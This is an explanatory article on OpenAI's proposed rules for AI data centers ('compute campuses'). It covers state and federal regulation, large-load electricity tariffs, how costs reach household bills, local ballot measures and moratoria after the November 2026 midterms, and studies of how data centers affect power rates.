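# OpenAI's Compute Campus Policy Blueprint: What It Asks of Governments That Host AI Data Centers

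## What the blueprint is and who regulates data centers

The Compute Campus Policy Blueprint proposes federal, state and local rules for large AI data centers in the United States. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published it on November 5, 2026, and calls these sites "compute campuses". A data center houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest of those that train and run AI models can draw as much electricity as a city. People who live near them have complained about power bills, water use, noise and falling house prices.

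OpenAI released the blueprint with the National Community Compact, a list of promises about its own conduct, including paying for its electricity and publishing its construction plans. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026), the promise to pay for power applies to future US campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates. OpenAI also plans to publish a version of the compact for each site, called a local compact. No legislature passed the compact, so OpenAI's compliance is voluntary.

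The blueprint is a policy paper in which OpenAI asks lawmakers to turn some of its own commitments into legal duties for AI companies in general (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). According to EconoTimes, the proposed rules would protect residents regardless of who builds nearby. The rules take effect only if a legislature or regulator adopts them.

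The difference in reach matters in places like Saline, Michigan, where residents protested in July 2026 against a data center that the developer Related Digital is building for Oracle and OpenAI (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI turns on the charm after voters turned on data centers*). A promise about campuses that OpenAI owns and operates would not cover a site that another company owns, but a state law modeled on the blueprint could.

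OpenAI had already promised in January 2026, before releasing the blueprint in November, to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026) traced that pledge to a similar one from Microsoft a week earlier. Anthropic followed in February, and Google made the same promise for a Wyoming site on the day the blueprint came out. The blueprint adds a request to make such payment compulsory. That would also suit the companies that have already promised to pay, since their competitors would face the same costs.

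### The timing of the release

The release came two days after the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of them had voiced concern about data centers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (2026). Voters also sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. "Voters made their concerns about data centers clear in this week's elections," wrote Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, in a LinkedIn post that Sataua quoted. He said the company needed to listen and respond with concrete action, and acknowledged that data centers had become a proxy for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control of their future.

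OpenAI says the pledges were in the works before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*), and reporting from before the election supports this. On November 1, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that Lehane's team had been stockpiling policy proposals since August, "some new and some repackaged", to release right after the midterms. The plan they described included the community compacts, the state legislation and the new name. The documents were therefore not a reaction to the election result, although OpenAI chose the moment with a harsher Washington in mind. VandeHei and Allen add that the company was also aiming at the politicians who will run for president in 2028.

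Lehane had meanwhile been arguing against the main alternative, a moratorium, or temporary ban on new construction. *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the day before the election, describes a memo in which Lehane suggested that support for a data center moratorium could become the 2028 equivalent of the 2002 vote for war in Iraq. In light of that memo, the blueprint looks like an offer to legislators under pressure to act, who could set conditions on construction instead of stopping it.

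### Why "compute campus"

OpenAI gives an economic reason for the name "campus". It argues in the blueprint that these sites contain specialized equipment and need recurring hardware upgrades, and that this work can create lasting demand for skilled workers and local suppliers after construction ends. A company spokesperson told Business Insider that the term better describes the infrastructure's scale and role, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's plan to make data centers less hated* (2026). VandeHei and Allen called the rebranding "intentionally provocative" and said OpenAI wants to set its sites apart from "legacy data centers".

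Allen Adamson, a veteran brand strategist, thinks the name oversells the buildings. "A campus implies a university, not a warehouse," Adamson told Sataua. The buildings hold servers and power equipment, and people do not go there to research or design AI. Adamson compared the change to Facebook renaming itself Meta while remaining a social media company. He said a new name works best after the product has improved, when customers have a reason to look again. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, expects the term to confuse residents at first and then make no difference. Once they understand what is being built, he expects them to still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that uses water and raises their energy costs.

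Neither critic disputes that the hardware needs replacing. Climate XChange's *Electricity Affordability and Reliability*, a policy toolkit for states, puts the useful life of servers at two to five years, so workers will have to install new ones repeatedly. The name doesn't show how much of that work will go to people who live nearby. The toolkit also identifies a risk in the short life of servers. Grid equipment may last 30 years, so a data center can close long before the lines that serve it are paid off.

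### The recommendations and the bodies they address

Deutscher lists three recommendations in the blueprint. OpenAI wants lawmakers to make developers cover their electricity costs and to limit developers' use of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which oblige local officials to keep a project's details secret. It also wants AI companies to receive incentives for using less power when the grid is under stress. The plan that VandeHei and Allen described before the release also proposed state legislation to give people a meaningful say in how projects are built and what benefits they receive.

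The term "lawmakers" covers several bodies with quite different powers. For each proposal, the table lists the bodies that could adopt it under current law and those that would then have to act on it.

| Recommendation | Who could adopt it | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cover their electricity costs | State legislature or utility commission for retail prices; Congress or FERC for interstate transmission charges | The utility writes the terms; the developer pays |
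| Incentives to use less power when the grid is under stress | Utility commission; FERC in wholesale markets | The utility or grid operator offers the terms; the developer cuts its use |
| Limits on NDAs | State legislature, or a local government for its own officials | The developer and local officials |
| A say for residents in how projects are built and what benefits they receive | State legislature | Local government runs the process; the developer takes part |

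### Who decides what

Cities and counties control land use. They write the zoning rules that determine where a data center may go, issue or refuse permits, and attach conditions such as noise limits or a minimum distance from homes. Many also grant tax breaks, such as lower property taxes for a fixed number of years.

Local governments hold these powers because states grant them. In *Memo to New Governors and Legislators on Effective Data Center Reform*, LeRoy (2026) argues that reform should start with the states because they both enable and regulate local land-use and incentive practices. LeRoy formerly directed Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies to companies. A state legislature can change the procedure in every county at once, and LeRoy wants legislatures to require full advance disclosure of projects in 2027 so that residents have time to organize. A state could also restrict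 NDAs in every county, while a county can only restrict its own.

States also control the retail electricity prices that homes and businesses pay. In each state, a utility commission applies laws written by the legislature and approves what regulated utilities may charge and, to varying degrees, what they may build. In most states, city-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives set their own prices, so a rule that works only through the commission would not cover data centers that buy power from those suppliers.

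The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power sales, in which producers sell to utilities and other suppliers. The Federal Power Act of 1935 leaves retail sales, local distribution lines and most decisions about power plants to the states. FERC also approves the rules of regional grid operators such as PJM, which runs the grid and the power market in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC. FERC does not regulate wholesale prices in most of Texas, because that area has a largely separate grid.

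This boundary limits what any one state can do about data center costs. A state commission can make a data center pay for the substation next to it, but it cannot rewrite the rules of PJM's market and must generally let a utility recover wholesale costs that FERC has approved.

### How the cost of a plant or line reaches a household bill

Engineers measure a data center's demand in megawatts. A megawatt is one million watts, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. Both are rates of use at a given moment, while a household bill counts the energy used over a month, in kilowatt-hours. According to *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026), an average household uses 10,566 kilowatt-hours a year, and a very large data center might have a capacity of 200 megawatts and run at half of that on average. Such a site would use as much electricity as about 83,000 homes. A gigawatt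 drawn around the clock would match the use of about 830,000 homes. An earlier OpenAI infrastructure paper (2025) described a gigawatt more modestly, as roughly enough for a small American city, and put the capacity of all US power plants at 1,251 gigawatts.

A utility often has to build new equipment to serve a customer of that size. When the utility owns that equipment, the cost reaches customers' bills in four steps.

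1. The utility forecasts demand, then builds a line, a substation or, in some states, a power plant.
2. In a rate case, a formal proceeding before the utility commission, the utility asks to recover the money. The commission decides which costs were reasonable and how much the utility may collect each year. That sum is operating costs, plus taxes, plus depreciation (a yearly share of the purchase price), plus a percentage return on the part of the investment that customers have not yet repaid.
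3. The commission divides the total among classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories, often according to how much each class uses when demand is highest.
4. The commission approves a tariff. In this field a tariff has nothing to do with imports; it is a utility's published list of prices and terms for a class of customer.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the third step affects who pays. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines and a substation for one data center, the equipment lasts 30 years, and the commission allows an 8 percent return. Depreciation is $10 million a year and the first-year return is $24 million, so customers owe $34 million that year before operating costs and taxes. If the commission assigns all of it to the data center, other customers pay nothing. If it divides the cost by share of peak demand, and the data center accounts for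 a tenth of that peak, the data center pays $3.4 million and other customers pay $30.6 million for equipment the utility would not otherwise have built. If the data center shuts after five years, the utility still has $250 million of its investment to recover.

The forecast in the first step can also be wrong. *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026), a report on the website of New Mexico's utility commission, quotes an assessment that data centers' demand is perhaps the hardest to forecast of any large use of electricity today. A utility may build for demand that never arrives, and its other customers can end up paying for what it built.

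Regulators have so far responded mainly with large-load tariffs, which set separate prices and contract terms for very large customers. *Infrastructure Risk*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recommends a separate class for any customer able to use more than 20 megawatts. Utilities in some states have asked their commissions to create one. The number of active and proposed large-load tariffs has risen sharply since early 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research reported in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026). Upfront payments and exit fees protect other customers if a data center leaves early. A ramp schedule fixes how quickly the data center's demand will grow, so the utility can build for something firmer than a forecast.

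Costs also reach households through wholesale markets, where a state's large-load tariff protects them much less. PJM runs a capacity market, an auction that pays power suppliers to be available in a future year. PJM estimates how much capacity the region will need, suppliers offer capacity at a price, and all accepted suppliers in an area generally receive the same price. The companies that sell electricity to households pay a share of the cost and pass it on to their customers.

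Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a region needs 1,000 megawatts of capacity at $100 per megawatt per day. A new data center adds 50 megawatts, and the auction price rises to $120 because PJM has to accept more expensive offers. The data center pays $6,000 a day for its own capacity. The other customers still need 1,000 megawatts, but together they pay $20,000 a day more. A rule that developers must cover their electricity costs would not prevent that increase unless it also counted a data center's effect on the price everyone else pays.

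## Siting decisions and residents' say

The published summaries of the blueprint list nothing that would change who decides where a data center goes. Deutscher and EconoTimes mention no recommendations on zoning, moratoria, local vetoes, minimum distances from homes, how fast officials should issue permits, or when developers must consult residents.

The blueprint's recommendations also do not mention the state legislation on residents' say that VandeHei and Allen had described before the release. OpenAI promises early involvement in the compact instead, so the promise covers only its own future campuses. It extends the idea to other developers only as a principle. In *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, which announced both documents, the company wrote that host communities "should have a clear say". It also called for giving residents a say "while plans can still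 change" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities*, 2026) and wrote that people should be able to count on this wherever companies build AI infrastructure.

A spokesperson told Sataua that OpenAI wants lasting local jobs, "with communities having a say in how they're built". The statement covers how data centers are built, so a town could cite it when asking for a smaller site or a different cooling system. To keep a data center out entirely, a town would have to rely on its own zoning powers.

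In Effingham County, Georgia, for example, residents became involved in OpenAI's planned campus early enough to influence its design, but after the company had chosen the site, an industrial park called the Savannah Gateway Industrial Hub. OpenAI announced the project well before construction and said that significant work remained on design, phasing and financing, according to Converge Digest. Residents have since helped shape a grant for school meals.

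### Where public input can change the outcome

A large project needs land, zoning, power and permits, and developers usually seek a tax break as well. They often pursue several of these at once, and the order varies, but a common sequence is as follows.

1. The developer buys an option on the land, a contract that gives it the right to purchase at an agreed price within a set period. This is a private deal, and residents have no say in it unless the land is public. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer proposed an $8 billion, 800-megawatt data center campus on the site of a former General Motors plant, which the city owns. Opponents responded with an initiative to require a public vote on any project there worth more than $450 million, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.
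2. If the zoning does not allow a data center, the developer asks the city or county to change it. The local government holds a public hearing and its elected members vote. They can refuse, or approve on conditions such as a greater distance from homes. In some states, including Ohio, residents can then collect signatures to put the decision to a popular vote. Land that already has industrial zoning may skip this step altogether.
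3. The developer asks the utility for power. Many developers do this before they seek rezoning, because a site without electricity is worth little to them. Residents can comment if the utility commission reviews the contract, but the commission's job is to judge prices and reliability, and it has no mandate to decide whether the town wants the project.
4. The developer negotiates a tax agreement, and the city or county usually votes on it in public. Refusal can sink a project that depends on the tax break, though a rich developer may build without one. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where OpenAI's partners are building a campus, residents approved a measure that requires voters' consent for tax incentives, MultiState reports.
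5. The developer applies for building and environmental permits, such as air permits for backup generators. Officials check the plans against existing rules and generally have to approve an application that complies. Public comments can change details at this point but seldom the location.
6. Construction begins. A new zoning rule generally does not bind a project that is already lawfully under way, a principle that lawyers call vested rights. Voters in Trenton, Ohio, passed a ban while Amazon Web Services was already building a 250-megawatt data center there. Under that principle, such a ban is more likely to stop the next data center than the current one.

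Residents have the most power at the rezoning vote, because elected officials can reject a zoning change for broad policy reasons. But by the hearing, the developer may have spent months in talks with the landowner, the utility and local officials, often under confidentiality agreements, while residents may have known about the project for only a few weeks.

OpenAI promises to engage people "early enough" but does not say at what stage. It could mean before the company signs an option on the land, or shortly before a rezoning hearing. OpenAI also says it will share its construction plans, but that would come too late to affect siting. Deutscher reported that it will share them before building starts, but the announcement, as quoted by Slashdot, says only "before operations begin", when the buildings could already be finished.

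Some of the blueprint's other recommendations would help residents indirectly. Limits on NDAs could let them hear about a project sooner, and public terms for tax incentives would show them what a developer is offering when the tax agreement comes to a vote. Neither would guarantee a hearing before a site is chosen. A state could guarantee one by requiring public notice a fixed number of days before officials first vote on a project, which is closer to the advance disclosure that LeRoy recommends.

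### From faster permits to residents' input

OpenAI's earlier policy papers treated siting mainly as a question of speed. OpenAI (2024) wrote in its November *Infrastructure Blueprint for the US* that "capital flows determine where and how the infrastructure is built." The paper proposed AI Economic Zones, where states would speed up permits and approvals for data centers and for the wind farms, solar arrays and dormant nuclear reactors that could power them. In return, states and local communities would get a share of the computing power, Data Center Dynamics reported. Faster approval, however, would tend to leave residents less time to contest a project.

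In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) sent the Department of Energy proposals for building AI infrastructure on the department's land. Local zoning usually has less force on federal land, so building there would be another way to shorten the process.

In the September 2025 paper, OpenAI argued from competition with China. It described an "Electron Gap" in which China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and had 33 nuclear reactors under construction, while the United States had none. In a filing to the White House science office the next month, OpenAI (2025) put the American addition at 51 gigawatts, about an eighth of China's. If the country is in such a race, every month a county spends on a rezoning sets the country back. This argument does not account for what the county might learn from the hearing.

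OpenAI had begun to put more emphasis on residents by January 2026, about ten months before the midterms. In *Stargate Community* (2026), the company promised that each site in Stargate, its data center program, would have a plan "driven by community input".

According to Smart Cities Dive, the 2024 paper also asked for federal help with energy through a National Transmission Highway Act and government commitments that would reduce private investors' risk. The table compares the earlier requests with the 2026 blueprint as Deutscher and EconoTimes describe it.

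| Earlier request | What happened to it in the 2026 blueprint |
|---|---|
| Faster state permits in AI Economic Zones (2024) | Dropped |
| A share of computing power for host communities (2024) | Dropped; the compact instead promises investment in priorities that residents help select |
| A law to expand transmission lines, fiber and gas pipelines (2024) | Kept in part: Congress would speed up transmission upgrades |
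| Government promises to buy energy from costly new projects (2024) | Replaced by a request to restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity |
| Much faster growth in power supply (2025) | Kept in part, through the requests on transmission and clean electricity |

The additions are mostly duties for developers, including financial guarantees for other electricity customers, limits on NDAs, public reporting, and the return of tax breaks when a company falls short of its commitments. OpenAI still wants Congress to speed up work on the grid, but it no longer asks states to approve data centers faster, which would have been a hard request to make in the week of the midterms.

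### The ballot measures of November 3

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a Ballotpedia report, found that the 41 local measures were spread over ten states and that the industry won only one. That win came in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a plan to require a review of certain developments, including data centers.

Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers. Bonatesta counts five full bans among these, three in Ohio, and twelve partial bans, eight in Ohio. In the industry's 13 other losses, voters rejected proposals that favored development. Not all of these results are legally binding. For example, some of the seven measures in Illinois were advisory questions, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

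Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and their limits varied. In Sunbury, where Amazon had proposed a $2 billion campus, 79 percent of voters backed a ban on data centers over 25 megawatts. In Perry, 87 percent voted to require developers of very large data centers to post financial guarantees and meet noise limits if they want tax breaks (Gioino, 2026, *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*). OpenAI offered financial guarantees of its own two days later.

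Grove City residents voted 55 to 45 percent to require a public vote on any project that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or use more than half a million gallons of water a day. The measure had the narrowest majority of the three, and it did not ban any projects outright. It is the most direct form of local veto, because residents themselves can reject a particular project after the council has approved it.

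Gioino concludes that voters wanted to put a price on construction, not stop it. The result in Perry supports that view, but the bans fit it less well. Gioino points out that most of them apply only above a certain size, so a modest server farm can still be built. A 25-megawatt data center running around the clock uses as much electricity as about 21,000 homes, which is a lot for a small town, but the AI campus proposed for Janesville would be 32 times that size. A 25-megawatt limit therefore effectively bans the sites that a company like OpenAI most wants to build.

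Some of the votes have already affected projects. After Hubbard, Ohio, passed a ban by 76 to 24 percent, the mayor said a proposed 300-megawatt data center was dead.

The 40-to-1 record probably overstates how united the country is, because measures tend to reach the ballot in towns where opponents are already organized. Polls are a better guide to general opinion, and they also show majority opposition, though by smaller margins. More than 70 percent of Americans in a poll that Gioino cites would oppose a data center near them, with rising power prices as the top reason. Trapnell reports that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction in an October survey by Bowling Green State University. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 percent of respondents nationally favored a pause in both AI development and data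 center construction, so some of them may have been thinking mainly about AI.

### Moratoria in force and proposed

Local governments often use a moratorium to gain time. A town with no zoning rules for data centers can stop accepting applications for some months while it writes them. Gioino reports that Ohio alone had 125 data center moratoria by the time of the midterms.

States have been slower to act. Lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced bills for a temporary ban by May 2026, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026). Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState says opponents then turned to local ballot measures. In November, voters in one Maine community approved a partial ban.

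In Ohio, a citizens' group proposed a constitutional amendment to permanently ban new data centers with a peak load above 25 megawatts statewide. The group needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1 from at least half of the state's counties, according to the OSU Farm Office. The 21 Ohio measures that people voted on in November were all local. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor, promised to halt construction until the legislature acted.

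Texas intervened at the utility stage when Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused new grid connections for data centers in August 2026. Such a pause can stop a project even where the local government supports the project. OpenAI wrote to Abbott the same month about its commitment to responsible development in the state. In November, Texans elected a successor to Abbott who had promised a data center freeze.

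These actions have support in both parties, which makes it harder for OpenAI to wait for a friendlier legislature. A town can lift its moratorium once it has adopted zoning rules, and a state can lift a pause on grid connections once it has settled who pays. Laws like those the blueprint proposes would help states settle that question, but towns would still have to write their own siting rules.

### Local vetoes and statewide standards

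One argument for a local veto is that neighbors hear the cooling fans and lose the farmland, and no state rule can anticipate every stream, school or road. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists local control among voters' main concerns, alongside electricity costs. A veto also gives a town bargaining power, because a developer who needs its approval has much more reason to offer quieter equipment or a larger buffer of land than one who is sure of approval.

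Developers may also benefit from a clear local decision. Gioino compares OpenAI's position to that of mining companies, which use the term "social license" for the continuing consent of the people near a project. Without that consent, a company that holds every permit can still face lawsuits and hostile officials. If residents vote before construction, the company at least learns whether they support the project before it has spent most of its money.

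A local veto does little about the most common complaint, the electricity bill. Suppose Sunbury turns a campus away and the developer builds it in the next county, on the same utility's grid. Sunbury's residents could still help pay for the new lines and the higher capacity prices, but they would receive none of the property tax. Only the state or a federal regulator can set the rules that divide those costs. A small town may also lack the staff to check a developer's claims about noise or water, and developers can make neighboring towns compete for a campus.

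Some advocates of faster construction want siting decisions made well above the town level. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes a federal program that would concentrate AI data centers in selected regions, where fewer parties would have to agree and sites could share the cost of electrical equipment. The proposal notes that companies can place the computers that train AI models wherever power is available. This supports the case for zones, but it also weakens the case for overriding any single town, since the developer can build elsewhere. Developers have a problem when many towns refuse at once, as in Ohio.

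Business groups in Ohio have argued against a blanket ban. Lindsey Short of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association said that "Ohio should not slam the door on major technology investment", but added that the frustration behind calls for a ban "does not come out of nowhere".

A statewide standard can preserve the local veto or override it. It can set minimum distances from homes and guarantee a hearing everywhere, while letting towns require more. Or it can let a project that meets the state's rules go ahead over a town's objection. States have gone in both directions on renewable energy. A 2023 Michigan law lets developers of large wind and solar projects seek state approval when local rules are stricter than the state's. In 2021, Ohio gave its counties the power to block such projects.

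The state rules OpenAI proposes would set minimum disclosure and payment requirements in every community, and each town could still refuse a project. Neither Deutscher nor EconoTimes reports that OpenAI asks states to override local refusals or that it endorses a town's right to refuse.

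## Who pays for new power plants and grid upgrades

OpenAI's main request to the states is that their utility commissions make large electricity customers pay the additional costs they create, and protect other customers if a project falls through.

*Who pays for the AI power boom?* (Harder, 2026) explains that data centers already pay for the electricity they use and generally for their connection to the grid. The rules are less clear for new power plants and upgrades to the wider grid, because utilities can spread those costs among all their customers. A new state rule would make the most difference to who pays for these plants and upgrades.

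The compact already commits OpenAI to financial assurances at its own future campuses in case a project is delayed, reduced or canceled, Sataua reports.

### How a large-load tariff works

Commissions usually put these obligations into a large-load tariff. Most of these tariffs have six main terms.

The tariff covers only customers above a size threshold, which commissions have set anywhere from 25 to 100 megawatts. A low threshold also covers steel mills and large factories, unless the commission limits the tariff to data centers. A high threshold gives developers a reason to split a campus into several smaller accounts, so some tariffs apply the threshold to the combined load of all a company's sites in the area.

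Contract length sets how long the customer must keep paying. Utilities want long contracts because their equipment lasts for decades, while developers want short ones because they can't predict how much power their computers will need in ten years. Commissions often add a ramp period of a few years while the developer finishes the buildings.

A large customer's electricity bill has two main parts. The energy charge depends on the kilowatt-hours the customer uses and mostly covers fuel or purchased power. The demand charge depends on the customer's highest rate of use, in kilowatts, and mostly covers power plants and lines, which cost the same however much they are used. The minimum charge sets a lower limit on the demand charge when a customer uses less power than it reserved.

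Developers often set up a separate company for each site, and if that company fails, its parent may owe nothing. A commission can therefore require financial assurance in the form of cash, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from the parent. The amount matters as much as the form, because a deposit worth two years of minimum charges would cover only a small part of what remains if the customer went bankrupt in the third year of a 14-year contract.

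A customer owes an exit fee if it leaves early or gives up part of its reserved power. Under some tariffs, the fee equals several years of minimum charges. The utility may reduce the fee if it finds another customer for the power.

Finally, the customer may have to pay for upgrades before construction starts. This usually applies to equipment that serves one site, such as a substation and the line that feeds it. Upfront payment is the strongest of the six protections because the utility invests none of its own money in the equipment and has nothing to recover from other customers later.

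Suppose a data center reserves 500 megawatts at a demand charge of $15 per kilowatt per month, with a minimum charge based on 85 percent of the reserved capacity. If half the buildings are late and the site uses only 200 megawatts, it still owes $15 for each of 425,000 kilowatts, or $6.375 million a month. Without the minimum, it would owe $3 million for the 200,000 kilowatts it used.

Without the extra $3.375 million a month, the utility would have to seek that money from other customers. Those customers are still exposed to some of the cost. A site that used all 500 megawatts would pay $7.5 million a month, so if the utility needs that much to cover its equipment, it is $1.125 million short.

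### The tariffs that states have approved

Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, has adopted one of the stricter tariffs. In November 2025, its State Corporation Commission created a rate class called GS-5 for Dominion Energy customers that need 25 megawatts or more. Starting in January 2027, these customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve, and at least 60 percent of the generation capacity.

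The lower percentage applies to power plants, which are usually more expensive than the grid equipment. If the whole demand charge in the example above were for power plants, a 60 percent minimum would bring in $4.5 million a month instead of $6.375 million. The minimum is lower for power plants because a utility can sell a plant's output to another customer, while a substation next to an empty data center is of little use to anyone. But the protection then depends on how much the utility can get for the spare power.

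AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area, stopped accepting new data centers in March 2023 because its transmission lines could not carry the load. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff that let the company resume. For up to 12 years, new data centers above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve. They also have to prove they can afford it, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel. Technology companies had objected that a tariff for data centers alone was discriminatory.

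AEP Ohio's queue of proposed data centers shrank from about 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000 once developers had to back their requests with money. Many of the requests had evidently been speculative. Developers often apply to several utilities for the same project and build wherever they get power first. According to *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026), regulators elsewhere are also using large-load tariffs to screen out speculative projects. This screening benefits households even if no data center ever pays an exit fee, because a utility with a more realistic forecast builds less.

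The table gives the main terms of five tariffs.

| Utility | Customers covered | Contract length | Minimum charge | Commission's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion Energy, Virginia (GS-5) | 25 MW and above | 14 years | 85% for lines, 60% for power plants | November 2025, for service from January 2027 |
| AEP Ohio | New data centers above 25 MW | Up to 12 years, including a ramp of up to 4 | 85% | July 2025 |
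| Indiana Michigan Power, Indiana | 70 MW at one site, or 150 MW across a company's sites | 12 years after a ramp of up to 5 | 80% | February 2025 |
| Evergy, Kansas | 75 MW and above | 12 years after a ramp of up to 5 | 80% | November 2025 |
| Consumers Energy, Michigan | 100 MW and above | 15 years | 80% | November 2025 |

Some of the largest projects, such as the Oracle and OpenAI site in Saline, Michigan, have individual contracts instead. In December 2025 Michigan's commission conditionally approved the site's contracts with the utility DTE Electric, which run for 19 years and have an 80 percent minimum. As written, these terms are at least as strong as those in most of the tariffs. But the commission approved the contracts without a hearing in which opponents could question witnesses, and DTE kept parts of them secret. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* recommends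 that public tariffs govern all rates and terms that utilities offer large customers, which would rule out such secret terms.

OpenAI also has an individual agreement for its planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia. The company said it had committed to pay the project's full infrastructure and service costs, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026). If the blueprint led states to require public tariffs, residents could compare a commitment like this with the terms other customers get.

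A legislature can also set rules that its utility commission must follow. Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 requires a separate customer class for data centers above 20 megawatts and contracts of at least ten years. Harder reports that more than half of states have taken or considered steps to protect residential customers, such as special rates or a requirement that data centers pay for infrastructure built for them. Many of these measures are still proposals, and Congress is also considering a bill.

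OpenAI's request is therefore close to what some commissions already require. It would matter most in states without such a tariff, and at city-owned utilities and cooperatives if the legislature covers them too.

### When the contract ends before the plant is paid off

None of the contracts in the table lasts as long as a power plant. Suppose a utility builds a $1.5 billion plant for one data center and writes off the cost evenly over 30 years, at $50 million a year. If the data center pays every bill on a 14-year contract and then leaves, it will have covered $700 million of that cost. The utility will still have $800 million to recover, plus a return on the unpaid balance.

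The exit fee would not apply here, because the customer stayed until the contract ended. The minimum charge can leave a further gap during the contract. If the data center used so little power that it paid only a 60 percent minimum, it would cover $420 million of the plant's cost over the 14 years. The utility would have to find the other $280 million elsewhere during that time, and would still have $800 million left to recover after the contract ended.

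Whether the $800 million becomes a loss depends on demand for power in year 15. If demand is still growing, the utility can sell the output to a factory or another data center, and other customers might gain from having an older, partly paid-off plant. But contracts that start between 2027 and 2030 would end between 2041 and 2044, so if the AI industry slumps around then, a utility could lose several of its largest customers within a few years and find nobody to replace them.

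A commission could close the gap by requiring the developer to pay off the plant before the contract ends. Over 14 years, that would cost about $107 million a year before any return, more than twice the annual cost over 30 years. The commission could also ask for a longer contract, or require the developer to buy power from a plant that somebody else finances. All three options shift risk from households to the developer, who will want a lower price or look for a state with easier terms.

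### What studies have found about household bills

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' bills. It adds to the utility's costs, but it also buys a lot of electricity, which spreads the cost of existing equipment over more sales.

Suppose a utility has yearly costs of $1 billion and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, for an average price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center adds $100 million in costs and 2 billion kilowatt-hours in sales, the average falls to about 9.2 cents. If it adds $300 million in costs for the same sales, the average rises to about 10.8 cents.

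Customers get the lower price only if the commission sets rates using the new sales figure. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, argues that some utilities combine updated costs with older, lower sales figures. In the example, dividing $1.1 billion in costs by the old 10 billion kilowatt-hours gives a rate of 11 cents. At that rate, the utility would collect $1.32 billion on costs of $1.1 billion until its next rate case. A large-load tariff would not prevent this because the problem is how the commission sets everyone else's rates.

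Georgia Power projects that its large-load agreements and expected growth, including OpenAI's campus, will save its customers about $950 million a year from 2029. Newsroom America reports that this would be worth at least $15 a month to a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The forecast comes from the company that sells the power, and it depends on growth that hasn't happened yet.

Research on past bills is less clear. *Have data centers raised your electric bill?* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities largely fund, supports the utilities' case. It found that data centers modestly lowered retail rates between 2015 and 2024, and that doubling data center capacity cut residential prices by roughly 4 percent. Earlier work had already shown that prices tended to fall where sales grew, but developers may choose places where power is cheap. EPRI used a statistical method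 meant to remove the effect of that choice, so its result is more informative than a plain comparison of states.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached the opposite conclusion for a similar period. In *Who Pays for Growth?*, they estimated that the arrival of data centers raised retail rates by 2.7 percent on average and residential rates by 2.1 percent. The paper used data from 2010 to 2024 and found an average increase of 5.6 percent at investor-owned utilities, a smaller increase at publicly owned ones and none at cooperatives, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At the July 2026 price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 2.1 percent increase costs an average household about $40 a year.

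The two results are hard to reconcile fully, but the MIT paper partly explains the difference by showing that prices rose less where utilities made better use of their existing equipment. A data center that uses spare capacity spreads existing costs over more electricity sales, as EPRI found, but a utility without spare capacity has to build more to serve one. Prices could therefore have fallen at utilities with spare capacity in the same years that they rose at others.

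A Harvard and University of Pennsylvania working paper by Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine covers more recent years. They studied 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them, and estimated what prices would have been without the capacity that data centers added between 2020 and 2025. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, reports that the added capacity raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4 percent of the total increase over the period. At that rate, the same household would pay about $18 more a year. The added capacity raised industrial prices by $5.40 per megawatt-hour, about 15 percent of their increase.

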